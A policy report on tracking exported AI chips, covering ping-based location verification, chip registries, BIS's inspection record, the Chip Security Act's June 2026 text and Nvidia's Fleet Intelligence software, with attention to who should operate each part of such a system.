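# Private operators of AI chip tracking: delegation, conflicts of interest and certification

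## What a chip-tracking system does, and the jobs in it

AI chips are specialised processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. Chip designers such as Nvidia and AMD sell them to data centres worldwide, directly or through server makers and distributors, and the United States restricts where the most advanced ones may go. Chip tracking means checking, after the sale, that a chip is still where it should be. A government can do this checking itself or delegate parts of it to private operators, which may be chip designers, cloud companies, firms that sell location software, or auditors whose competence and independence it has formally approved. No government has yet run an approved scheme of this kind for AI chips, so what follows mostly describes proposals and prototypes.

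### Export controls and diversion

The United States began restricting exports of AI chips in 2022. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025), the aims were to limit China's supply of the most advanced chips, keep an American lead in the technology and restrict military uses of AI. The controls cover data-centre chips such as Nvidia's H100, but not ordinary gaming cards. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers and enforces them.

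Diversion is the movement of an exported chip to a place or user that its export authorisation does not allow. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), described the usual pattern in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. A shipment may hold a handful of chips or 10,000. Nobody knows the total, but AI Frontiers reported an estimate of about 100,000 chips for 2024, with a range from tens of thousands to a million.

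In November 2026 BIS announced licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-headquartered companies that meet reporting requirements. BIS cited "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" in those countries, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). But a licence governs the shipment of chips, and most problems start after they arrive. This is why there is interest in tracking and in the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks on exported chips. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, the bill was close to passage in early December 2026 as part of the annual defence bill.

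### How ping-based location verification works

The leading proposal estimates a chip's location from how long its replies take to reach servers at known places. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, IAPS, 2024) set out this method for AI chips and compared it with the alternatives. Satellite positioning did badly in the comparison because its signals may not reach chips inside a data centre and can be faked. One group of researchers built a working GPS spoofer for about $200.

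Before chips leave the factory, the designer gives each one a secret cryptographic key, stored in a protected part of the hardware. The chip uses this key to sign messages, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm which chip signed them, because the signature can't be produced without the secret key. In a process called attestation, the chip signs a message to prove its identity and the state of its software. Recent Nvidia and AMD chips already contain security modules, which IAPS thought the designers could adapt with a firmware update.

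Once the chip is running in a data centre, its owner has to configure the firewall to let in messages from outside, which ordinary security settings block. According to an unsigned technical note with the same title as the IAPS report, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, most AI chips cannot exchange these messages on their own, so the ordinary processor beside them relays the messages. The designer must make sure that this processor can only pass on signatures, not create them.

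The servers need to authenticate themselves too, particularly where the chip does the timing. Scott Best of the chip-security company Rambus told Semiconductor Engineering, in *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, that the owner of a private data centre could impersonate Google's servers and make a chip wrongly register that it was 5 milliseconds away from one.

The timed exchange starts when a landmark server, a server at a known location, sends the chip an unpredictable challenge. The chip signs the challenge and sends it back, and the landmark measures the round-trip time. Other landmarks do the same. Each repeats the exchange many times and keeps the shortest time, because congestion can only add delay.

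Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond (ms), roughly two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. Half the round trip is the time in one direction, so:

maximum distance in km = 200 × (round-trip time in ms ÷ 2)

A round trip of 10 ms means the chip is somewhere inside a circle with a radius of 1,000 km around the landmark. A second landmark gives a second circle, and the chip must be where the two overlap.

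IAPS worked through an example with real network timings, in which the landmark nearest to a Japanese buyer is in Osaka. If the chip is in a Tokyo data centre, the one-way trip takes 4.665 ms, which shows that the chip is within 933 km of Osaka and therefore not in China. If the chip is in Shanghai, the trip takes 24.24 ms, which shows only that it is within 4,848 km. That range includes both Tokyo and Shanghai, so the result neither rules out China nor confirms that the chip is there, and someone has to decide what to do about it.

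### From delay to a usable answer

Internet traffic rarely takes the straight line that the formula assumes. In one of the report's examples, a packet from Moscow to New York travelled 11,050 km instead of 7,500. In another, the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 ms, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. For 356 ms, the formula gives a maximum distance of 35,600 km. No two places on Earth are much more than 20,000 km apart, so that measurement cannot rule out any location.

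Operators can make location estimates more precise by calibrating. The landmarks ping one another over known distances and fit a curve that gives the greatest plausible distance for each delay. *BFT-PoLoc* (Sheng, Sevani and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system, built for blockchain networks. With 450 measuring servers, it could confirm an honest machine's position to within 100 km in about 45% of cases, and to within 1,000 km in about 95%. The unsigned note cites the same experiment as evidence of precision of about 100 km, which is generous because fewer than half the machines were located that precisely. The experiment also used ordinary internet hosts, not AI chips. An error of several hundred kilometres matters a good deal for a chip in Seoul, which is about 600 km from Qingdao in China, but hardly at all for one in Brazil.

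The easy way for a chip holder to fool an honest landmark is to delay the reply, by holding it back or sending it by a detour. He cannot send it early, because the chip has to receive the challenge before it can sign it. Added delay therefore only enlarges the circle of possible locations. The Shanghai chip in the example would have to answer Osaka in under 5 ms to pass for a chip in Tokyo, so slowing its reply from 24 ms to 40 ms would make that claim less plausible. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that regulators treat a chip as though it might be in a restricted country if the timing cannot rule that out. This would also bring honest owners with poor connections under suspicion.

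GeoComply's *The Chip Security Act* (2026) goes further, calling it physically impossible to make a chip appear closer than it is. GeoComply sells location analytics and wrote the paper with an advocacy group to urge Congress to pass the bill. The claim is true of the physical limit, given an honest landmark and a secure key, but not of a calibrated curve. Suppose that a 10 ms response normally means a chip is at most 600 km away in some region, because the public routes there are indirect. A smuggler who leases a straight private fibre could respond within 10 ms from 900 km away, making the chip appear to be within 600 km.

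Radio and laser links can in principle carry signals faster than fibre. An operator can allow for this by calculating with the speed of light in a vacuum, but a 10 ms round trip is then consistent with a distance of up to 1,500 km. IAPS expected such a test to fail to clear chips that really are close, perhaps more than half the time. If the operator reports a single most likely point instead of the whole area that the circles allow, an attacker can shift that point by adding delay for some landmarks and not others. The IAPS report cites a 2010 experiment in which attackers moved the apparent location by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of escaping detection.

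The measurement locates the chip's key rather than the chip itself. If a holder can copy the key into another machine, he can leave that machine in Malaysia to answer pings and run the real chip elsewhere. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that Nvidia did not design the relevant security features to resist advanced attacks by someone with physical access to the chip. Their alternative recognises a chip by small manufacturing differences that change how it runs a test program. It identified the right chip among 24 in 98.8% of single runs, and every time when they used the better of two runs. But each run took about 2.9 seconds, and a variation of 10 ms shifts the distance estimate by 1,000 km, so for now the system has to rely on keys.

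### The registry and the second look

Without further records, a tracking system can only check whether a chip might be in a forbidden country. A chip registry lets it check whether the chip is where its owner said it would be, which is more useful. IAPS suggests that each entry hold the chip's identifier, the company that bought it and the place or country of deployment.

This makes cheating harder. A smuggler with a chip in Kaliningrad could add a little delay to obscure the 100 km between there and Gdańsk, but only if he had first registered the chip in or near Gdańsk. A chip registered in Canada but running in South Africa would need so much added delay that the delay itself would look suspicious.

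BIS has no central registry of the chips each site holds. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) note that its licence applications and export filings show what exporters have shipped over time, not what a site holds today. They propose a central registry under BIS, but acknowledge that including re-exports from third countries would require cooperation that some governments may not give.

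The last step is to repeat the measurements. Because networks change and single readings can mislead, the unsigned note proposes flagging a chip only when suspicious readings persist over hours or days. Repetition also catches chips that move after passing a first check. According to GeoComply, the news outlet The Information reported in December 2025 that suppliers to the Chinese company DeepSeek had installed chips in data centres outside China, waited for the inspection to pass, then dismantled them and shipped them to China. Such chips would stop answering pings. Chips also stop answering when they break, but this is rare: in one fleet of 1,056 Nvidia chips that Avellar and Grunewald cite, engineers replaced about 0.45% a year. Breakdowns are therefore unlikely to explain a whole rack going silent in one week. Pings cannot track chips between export and installation, when they have no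 power or network connection.

### The jobs

Physics limits how a chip holder can cheat, but it doesn't protect against a dishonest operator, meaning whoever runs the landmarks, the registry or the software that turns measurements into alerts. Sheng and colleagues explain that a chip holder can only lengthen the delay that an honest landmark measures, whereas a dishonest landmark can report any delay, longer or shorter. IAPS cites an experiment in which control of a third of the landmarks shifted the estimated location by about 700 km.

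The system is really a chain of separate jobs, and a government could give each to a different party.

| Job | What the work is | What a dishonest or careless operator could do |
|---|---|---|
| Issuing keys | Put a secret key in each chip and vouch for the public one | Leak or duplicate a key, so that a decoy answers for a diverted chip |
| Running landmarks | Keep secure timing servers at known places | Report false times, or let an intruder alter the clock |
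| Calibrating landmarks | Fit the curve that turns delay into distance | Set it too short, so that distant chips look near, or too long, so that honest owners look guilty |
| Keeping the registry | Record each chip's identity, owner and expected location | Omit chips, accept false addresses, rewrite entries later, or leak a customer's purchases to a rival |
| Estimating location | Combine the measurements into an area | Drop awkward readings, or report a confident point where the data support only a wide region |
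| Sorting alerts | Separate network faults from likely diversion | Write off a good customer's silent chips as faults, or bury real cases under false alarms |
| Reporting | Tell the government what the system found | Delay, soften or withhold the finding |
| Inspecting | Check the chips on site or by video | Warn the holder, or count labels without testing machines |
| Investigating | Establish who moved the chips, and how | Steer the inquiry away from a client, or tip off the suspect |
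| Punishing | Fine, prosecute, refuse licences, perhaps disable chips | Spare customers, hurt competitors, or switch off chips without authority |

Researchers have studied the technical failures in the table mainly as attacks by outsiders. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms*, for instance, considers false calibration, tampering with landmark clocks and the copying of keys. An operator already has the access that an outsider would have to break in to get. Most of the entries lower in the table are inferences from the nature of the work and are not based on recorded cases involving AI chips.

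American prosecutors alleged in 2026 that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro had prepared for an inspection by staging non-working replicas, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, in place of servers already on their way to China. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during the inspection. The accused were on the inspected side, but an inspector who only read the stickers would have produced the same clean report as a corrupt one. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that the company submit its representatives' names and credentials in advance, and that inspectors check these against the people they meet and test whether the equipment works. They also describe cheaper substitutes for a visit, such as a live video tour that the auditor directs, or an order to send a randomly chosen chip to an American embassy within a day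 or two.

It also matters which jobs the same company does. A company that both runs the landmarks and keeps the registry can make a false reading agree with the record, whereas if somebody else keeps the registry, the false reading might conflict with a true record.

### The candidates

IAPS left open who should verify locations, naming chip manufacturers and agencies such as BIS as possibilities. The list of candidates has since grown to five.

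The first possible operator is government. The number of landmarks needed would not by itself prevent a government from doing the work. IAPS estimated in 2024 that several dozen would be enough, and a later IAPS estimate, quoted by Transformer, is higher but still only 100 to 500.

At least one job is hard to do without the chip designer, because the designer controls the keys and the firmware. Avellar and Grunewald propose that the designer also set up the landmarks. Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing location software that uses its own servers.

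Cloud companies own data centres in many of the places where landmarks are needed. A demonstration on H100 chips used rented Google servers as landmarks. Cloud companies also hold large numbers of the chips to be tracked, so a cloud company might end up timing its own machines.

A specialist vendor such as GeoComply already checks locations in other regulated industries, though mostly on phones and computers. The last candidate is an accredited auditor, a person or firm that an authority has found competent and independent enough to check other people's claims. An auditor is better suited to inspections and reviews of records than to running servers around the clock. This option is hypothetical for now because BIS has no system for accrediting anyone to do this work.

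The chip's owner also has work to do under every version, though it is not on the list. In Avellar and Grunewald's scheme, BIS asks exporters or end users to start the pings themselves, which gives the party under suspicion some say over when the measurement happens. The government currently handles investigation and punishment, with BIS imposing civil penalties and the Justice Department prosecuting. Remote disabling would be a new power, and the ping method does not require it. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, who favours location checks, warned in Semiconductor Engineering that whoever could shut chips down might do so unilaterally.

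## Why a government would hand the work to others, and what US law allows

The usual argument for delegation is that BIS is too small to do the work itself. Avellar and Grunewald wrote in July 2026 that the bureau was struggling even with its existing checks, mainly because it had too little money and old technology. For fiscal year 2027 the Trump administration asked Congress to give BIS $450 million, but Avellar and Grunewald doubted that even the full amount would close the gap.

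Their guide to near-term checks names three actors that could carry out each one: BIS, with its existing enforcement staff; an exporting company, either voluntarily or as a condition BIS places on the export; or an independent auditor, if BIS set up an accreditation system. They think the most workable methods for now rely on private companies alongside BIS and need no large increase in government staff.

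Some of the checks in the guide have little to do with location. An exporter might search corporate filings for hidden links between a buyer and a restricted company, or compare the buyer's declared use of the chips with its known line of business. Exporters are a natural choice for this because they deal with the buyer before the sale. Responsibility for checking location is harder to assign because the checks continue for years after the exporter has been paid.

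### BIS's record with its own inspections

BIS makes two kinds of end-use check. Before a shipment, a pre-licence check establishes whether the buyer is genuine. Afterwards, an export control officer may visit the buyer for a post-shipment verification, to see whether the goods are there and being used as agreed. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined these visits in China and Hong Kong. In fiscal years 2020 to 2024, BIS selected 642 of about 9.35 million American exports there for verification, or roughly one in 14,600. It selected 84 in 2020, 238 in 2023 and 174 in 2024.

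The 9.35 million include goods of every kind, so the ratio doesn't measure how well BIS monitors AI chips. Smugglers also tend to import chips legally into a third country first, which these figures don't cover. But the figures give an idea of how many visits BIS makes in a destination for which it has tightened its rules.

The auditors found that 99 of the 642 verifications were still open in BIS's case-management system. BIS had never carried out 23 of them, which concerned goods worth about $1.75 million. The other 76 had missed BIS's deadlines, which give a specialist ten days to send a favourable result to a supervisor and five days to send an unfavourable or inconclusive one. Half of the 76 had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases specialists had not added Chinese parties with bad results to a BIS watch list, and in five they had not opened a preliminary investigation. BIS management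 learned of the backlog from the auditors.

The auditors attributed the problems mainly to weak supervision, and BIS accepted their recommendations. Software also contributed, because the system cannot alert anyone to an overdue case and supervisors have to go through the records one by one. In May 2026 the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2026) had already reported similar weaknesses in checks aimed at Russia and Belarus, including in how BIS chose risky shipments, recorded the results and followed them up.

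This supports delegation less than it first seems to. A private inspector would save BIS the trip, but BIS staff would still have to read the report, rate it and open a case, and 76 of the 99 verifications stalled at that stage. More private inspections would add reports to the same queue.

BIS has meanwhile added to its own workload. The rule that brought in licence requirements for Malaysia, Singapore and other countries took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), it also requires a licence, anywhere in the world, for advanced chips going to data centres that provide more than a set amount of remote computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, adds that a data centre can need a licence if it starts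 serving such a customer with chips it already has. Location pings and server counts would not detect this change, because the chips have not moved. BIS would need the data centre's records, so it would depend on private reporting even if its own staff ran every location check.

### What the checks would cost

In 2024 IAPS estimated that a software-only ping system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. It had several dozen landmarks in mind, but later raised its estimate to between 100 and 500. If the cost rose in proportion, 500 landmarks might cost around $10 million over those years, or about 2% of what the administration requested for BIS for 2027 alone. The staff who follow up alerts would presumably cost extra.

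Avellar and Grunewald describe on-site inspections as labour-intensive and costly, and recommend them for high-risk exports rather than routine use. But IAPS's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, which proposes accredited inspectors, estimates that inspections would cost only about $2.5 million a year per million chips, or 0.005% of the chips' purchase price. That would pay for about 70 inspections a month per million chips, enough for a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months, provided that inspectors visit sites with more chips more often.

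Suppose that inspectors choose sites afresh each month. For a chip's site to have a 95% chance of a visit within six months, it needs about a 39% chance each month, because the chance of escaping all six months is 0.61⁶, or about 5%. Seventy visits can achieve this only if a fairly small number of large data centres hold most of the chips. The calculation also assumes that each visit exposes any diversion at the site, so merely reading serial-number stickers would not be enough.

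The cost estimate also seems low. Seventy inspections a month is 840 a year, so $2.5 million allows about $3,000 for each visit to a foreign data centre, including testing whether the servers work. IAPS calls its figure an upper bound because auditors would have an incentive to find cheaper methods. Even if each visit cost ten times as much, the total would be $25 million a year per million chips, or 0.05% of their purchase price.

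The number of visits would be the harder problem for BIS. For each million chips, the plan needs nearly five times as many visits as BIS selected in China and Hong Kong in 2024, and BIS would have to recruit and train people to make them. IAPS argues that an auditor programme would "scale naturally" in a way that BIS's enforcement capacity does not. The case for outside inspectors is therefore mainly about staff, and holds even if inspections are cheap.

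In 2026 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared the costs and benefits of pings and physical inspections, which an accompanying report had picked as the best methods for verifying the location of AI chips. It found pings more cost-effective and concluded that the best approach would probably be a ping system with a small number of inspections. The comparison does not cover who should operate the system, but it does affect the argument about staff. If pings do most of the detecting and inspectors go mainly where something looks wrong, BIS needs far fewer visits than in the IAPS calculation and might be able to make them itself.

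Cost alone is a poor reason for BIS to give up control of the landmark servers. It could rent machines from cloud companies, as researchers did for the H100 demonstration, and still decide where they are located, who can log in and what happens to the readings. Hiring a contractor to run the servers for BIS is also quite different from letting an exporter run them and report the result to BIS, although private companies would do the work in both cases.

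### Reasons other than cost

BIS lacks the chip designer's access, so it can't write the firmware update that, according to AI Frontiers, Nvidia's chips would need before they could answer landmarks. But Nvidia doesn't have to run the landmarks or keep the registry. A landmark needs only the chips' public keys, which the designer can give to anyone.

Speed is a better reason to begin with the designer's servers. Nvidia had privately demonstrated its location software by December 2025, as an optional update for customers to install, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. BIS is still planning to replace the system in which it loses track of overdue inspections. A government that wanted some location data within months would probably get it sooner from Nvidia. The arrangement might then be hard to change, because customers would have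 installed the software and built their procedures around it.

BIS may also be unable to keep the data safe. A registry showing where every advanced chip is would interest thieves and foreign intelligence services. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, warned that any tracking system would become a cybersecurity vulnerability and could broadcast sensitive locations. For the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *BIS Needs to Improve Its Incident Response Capabilities to Handle Sophisticated Cyberattacks* (2025), investigators simulated attacks on the bureau's networks. MeriTalk reported that BIS did not detect them until the investigators deliberately set off alerts, and that its response then failed to remove them from the network. This is a good argument against putting the registry on BIS's networks as they were at the time. But it doesn't show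 that a private operator would do better, and another government agency could host the registry instead.

Foreign customers may also object to an American government server querying their machines. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, appeals to this concern when it says that "Companies—not the government—prove their chips remain in authorized locations". There is little evidence that private operation reassures anyone. After calls for location checks grew, China's cybersecurity regulator questioned Nvidia about whether such features could serve as backdoors for the United States, which Nvidia denied. The servers in Nvidia's design belonged to Nvidia, but customers who distrust the American government may also distrust an American company that has to answer to it.

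### What BIS can already require

BIS can require location checks for at least some exports without a new law. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* describes a 2025 precedent involving National Validated End User authorisations, which let approved companies receive chips for data centres in a given country. BIS made these conditional on the applicant being able to verify that the chips had not left that country, which left the work to the applicant, and listed delay-based location verification as one way to do it. The November 2026 rule removed the Data Center Validated End-User authorisation, so this route has probably closed, but BIS could put similar conditions into individual licences.

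The legal position is less simple for a general requirement. *Chip Wall* (Shao, 2026), a law-review note, considers chip geolocation under the Export Control Reform Act, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the CHIPS Act, and proposes a revised Chip Security Act. The Export Control Reform Act gives BIS most of its powers. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the federal law against hacking, so an operator who wants to query equipment in somebody else's data centre would be wise to get the owner's consent in the sales contract.

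### The Chip Security Act up to December 2026

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican from Arkansas, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, that version would require high-performance chips to have security mechanisms before export, possibly including export certificates, periodic location checks through servers, and software that authenticates the chip. By February 2026 the bill had 9 sponsors in the Senate and 33 in the House, according to ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*.

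The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its own version in March 2026. In late June Representative Bill Huizenga, a Republican from Michigan, offered a further version as an amendment to the House defence bill (Huizenga 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). The March text, which Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, directed the Commerce Secretary to require chip security mechanisms "to the maximum extent practicable". The June text requires them "to the extent consistent with the recommendations" that the Secretary will have sent to Congress. If he recommends only company attestations, the Act would not require anyone to build a landmark.

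Eastland reported on 4 December 2026 that Senate Banking Committee Chairman Tim Scott had given the last approval needed to include the Act in the final defence bill, and that the Act had undergone "minimal changes". Congressional leaders had not yet released the final text, and both chambers still had to pass the package. Eastland writes that the Act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad, which fits both the June and March texts, but does not say which version the negotiators changed. The clauses below come from the June text, and even small changes to the wording of some of them would matter a good deal.

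### Who does what under the June text

The amendment defines a "chip security mechanism" broadly enough to cover physical checks as well as software. It gives three examples and allows for others.

| Mechanism | Who does the work | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| On-site audits or inventories at the approved destination | It names nobody | Whether BIS, the exporter or an outside auditor makes the visit, how often, and with how much notice |
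| Company attestations that all chips are accounted for | A company with US headquarters, its subsidiary, or another entity that the Secretary finds reliable | What makes an entity reliable |
| Ping-based location verification | A "trusted landmark server" | Who runs the server, and who decides that it deserves trust |
| Any other mechanism | It names nobody | Almost everything, if the Secretary finds that it can demonstrate "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip |

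Company attestations let a company vouch for chips under its own control. An American cloud company with a data centre in Malaysia, for example, could certify periodically that its chips are all there. The Secretary can accept this only after determining that the company has verifiably certified its continuous and sufficiently secure control of the chips, including their operation, repair and disposal. This demanding condition would exclude a company that sells servers and keeps no control over them, but it applies only to American companies and their subsidiaries. Read literally, the law sets no such test for a foreign company that the Secretary has found "reliable", although he could add one in the regulations.

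The ping clause specifies even less about the operator. It calls for secure software or firmware but does not define "trusted". Nvidia, BIS, a cloud company or a specialist vendor could run the landmark. The clause does not stop a company from running the landmark that times its own chips. The amendment does not require operators or auditors to be accredited, and has no rules on who may own or pay them.

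The text also does not specify whether the designer, the server maker, the exporter or the buyer must provide the mechanism that the product is required to have. It requires the Secretary to seek public comments on guidance clarifying which categories of people the requirement covers. Companies that only manufacture chips to other companies' designs are exempt, as are chips inside the United States and those not designed or marketed for data centres.

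The Secretary may choose different mechanisms for different regions and parties. He could accept attestations from a large American cloud company in Japan while requiring pings and audits from a new distributor in Malaysia. The government could therefore trust some companies with more of the work than others, without a separate law for each case.

The Secretary may also do much of the work himself. Under the enforcement clause, he may verify the ownership and location of exported chips in any way he finds appropriate, and keep a record of each chip's location and current end user. For that record, he may demand information from anyone involved in the chip's design, manufacture, sale, physical security, oversight, distribution or export. The word "oversight" probably covers a private landmark operator or auditor too. Companies may carry the burden of proof, but the Secretary can check their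 answers and hold the location data, so the Action Fund's assurance that companies, not the government, would do the proving is only half right. Because the clause uses "may" throughout, he could comply with it without keeping a registry or running any checks of his own.

He may waive any requirement in the section if he determines all three of the following: that chip security mechanisms unduly burden American competitiveness, that they are inconsistent with national security interests, and that his existing export-control powers have not dealt adequately with problems caused by foreign chips outside the scheme. He must also consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy, and give Congress 30 days' notice with a detailed quantitative analysis. These requirements would make the waiver hard to use casually, though the text gives Congress no vote on it.

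The final rule may also require companies to tell BIS when a check fails, and the regulations must allow for countries with data-localisation or privacy laws. Both clauses affect where and how an operator could work.

### How quickly the requirements would arrive

The Secretary would have 210 days from enactment to report to Congress on the mechanisms he plans to propose, 270 days to publish draft regulations and a year to issue a final rule. If the President signed the defence bill at the end of December 2026, those deadlines would fall in late July, late September and late December 2027.

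BIS would have about two months between its report to Congress and its draft rule. That is little time to design a system for choosing operators, especially if BIS wants accredited auditors, who do not yet exist. A company that already had tracking software and servers would have an advantage when BIS decided which techniques were feasible. The amendment adds to that advantage because it directs the Secretary to use techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day of enactment.

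Stronger mechanisms would take longer. Within two years, and then annually for three more, the Secretary would have to assess possible improvements, including how easily someone could tamper with each method and what it would cost to defeat it at scale. He could then require the improvements within two years of finishing an assessment. Rehman objects that the deadlines are far too long given how fast AI is moving, and notes that the May 2025 version had shorter ones. She suspects industry pressure but offers no evidence. As she notes, the deadlines are upper limits, so Commerce could move faster.

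Rehman also objects to the word "periodic" in the clause on audits, because inspections at predictable times let a dishonest owner move things before the inspector arrives. She says she has no legal experience, but the point doesn't depend on any. The suppliers to DeepSeek who reportedly waited for an inspection to pass before dismantling their servers could easily have planned around a visit every June. "Periodic" does not rule out random visits, so BIS could specify them in the regulations or in its instructions to auditors.

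### The objections and the sponsors' replies

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and cosponsor of the bill, responded in November. He told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives working with him on the technical questions had said "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm Foster's account.

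Foster's word alone would be weak evidence. But on 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which Eastland says can track the location of processors for American government audits. That makes it hard to call the basic function infeasible. Such software can still fairly be called untested against a well-funded smuggler with physical access to the chips. Nvidia's software also doesn't show whether smaller designers could offer the same.

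The sponsors' side also replies that the bill doesn't prescribe a technology. The Action Fund points out that on-site audits would remain available for data centres with no outside connection, where pings can't work. The June text goes further. It limits the requirement to feasible techniques, calls for a cost analysis, and expressly does not direct the Secretary to mandate location mechanisms that need physical changes to hardware. These concessions answer much of the association's complaint, but they also leave more to the Secretary, which makes it less certain that anyone will run a ping system under the Act.

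Another objection is commercial. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a congressman who voted for tighter controls on satellites in 1998 regrets the result. Congress put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, and foreign manufacturers built satellites without American parts in response and advertised them as free of American controls. He fears that the Chip Security Act and two other bills would similarly drive customers to Chinese chips by adding cost and uncertainty. He notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

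The satellite case is a reasonable warning, since customers did have other suppliers. The Huawei figure is weaker evidence because those chips went to buyers in China, where American controls already restrict Nvidia's sales. They are little guide to whether a customer in Brazil or Malaysia would give up Nvidia because of a location check. The argument also covers three bills together, including one that restricts sales of chipmaking equipment, and a location check is a much smaller burden on a customer than a refused licence. The waiver in the June text is meant to address the concern, as is its request that the Secretary consider whether chips with security mechanisms could go to more countries. A check might therefore make American chips easier for some customers to buy.

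Hoefer argued in 2025 that the burden would fall mostly on honest companies, which would have to install unproven systems and report false alarms, while smugglers found ways around them. He also thought that location means little without context, since a chip in Singapore might be serving an American company or training models for a firm with ties to China. He is right about location, and the November 2026 rule on remote access is meant to fill that gap. The burden on honest companies depends partly on the operator. One who repeats measurements and investigates network faults will ask honest owners for fewer explanations than one who treats every late reply as smuggling.

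The final objection is that tracking would open the way to remote control of the chips. In a fact sheet on the bill, the Action Fund replies that the Act "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware, but the Act says only that nothing in the section may be construed to *direct* the Secretary to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functionality, such as a kill switch, or that meaningfully undermine its cybersecurity. This wording does not prohibit him from requiring a kill switch, and another clause preserves whatever enforcement authority he has under other laws. The Act also does not forbid Nvidia or a private operator from adding a remote shutdown voluntarily. Customers who want a firm promise against remote control would need it in their contracts, or in a regulation that binds the operator as well as the Secretary.

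## The chip designer as operator

Nvidia already runs a service, Fleet Intelligence, that could become the tracking system for the Chip Security Act. *Opt-In NVIDIA Software Enables Data Center Fleet Management* announced it in December 2025 as an optional way for customers to monitor the health of their chips. Once the requirement that Nvidia announced on 30 November takes effect for foreign neoclouds, which are cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips, Nvidia will collect evidence of diversion by its own customers.

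### How Fleet Intelligence works

The customer's administrator installs a small program, known as an agent, on each server and enrols it with Nvidia. A technical post that Nvidia published in May 2026 explains that the agent streams its readings to a cloud service that Nvidia manages. Customers log in to that service to see the readings, so Nvidia receives the data before they do. Press accounts differ on who gets the data. Mint's *Nvidia announces expanded national security, export control compliance programs* described a tool that lets customers verify where their products are, while NDTV Profit's *Export-Control Curbs* reported that Nvidia would see how customers use the hardware.

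The readings cover each chip's power use, temperature, workload, memory and errors, as well as the server's processor, disks and network. Nvidia says the agent collects only machine data and cannot change anything on the server. It has published the agent's source code so that customers can check this. According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, the service keeps the data for 365 days unless the customer changes this setting.

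Attestation is a separate step that runs once a day or on request. The agent obtains measurements of the chip's firmware and configuration, which the chip signs with a certificate that traces back to Nvidia. The agent sends them to Nvidia's attestation service, which compares them with the values Nvidia recorded when it built the firmware and returns a pass or a fail.

In May Nvidia offered attestation only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, although the service could also monitor the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Nvidia later added monitoring for still older chips such as the A100, according to the release notes in its *Fleet Intelligence* documentation. Without attestation, the service has to rely on the agent's report of a chip's identity. This gap is significant because vendors were openly selling H100s at a market in Shenzhen, according to a New York Times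 report that Transformer cited.

Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips. For comparison, Nvidia runs hundreds of thousands in its own cloud service, DGX Cloud. The new requirement will add chips at foreign neoclouds but does not apply to distributors or companies that buy chips for their own use. A shell company that imports servers and ships them on to China would never install the agent. Someone would have to compare sales records with the list of enrolled chips to notice this, and ask about chips that were sold but never enrolled.

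Some customers may adopt the service voluntarily. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a server company with a hub in Malaysia, said his company would install it if that helped get exports approved (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

### Where the location comes from

An Nvidia official said in December 2025 that the software could approximate a chip's location from delays in communication with Nvidia's servers, TRT World reported. Nvidia also confirmed to Reuters that Fleet Intelligence could identify the country a chip was in, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026). But Nvidia's technical post, its user guide and its release notes up to August 2026 do not describe measuring distance.

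The service labels each server with a "compute zone", which can stand for a data centre, a state or a country. The administrator can set the zone when enrolling a server, as Nvidia's *Usage* page explains. Since version 1.4.1 the agent has assigned servers to zones automatically, but the administrator can still specify the zone. A dishonest neocloud could therefore move a server from Malaysia to Shanghai and leave its label unchanged.

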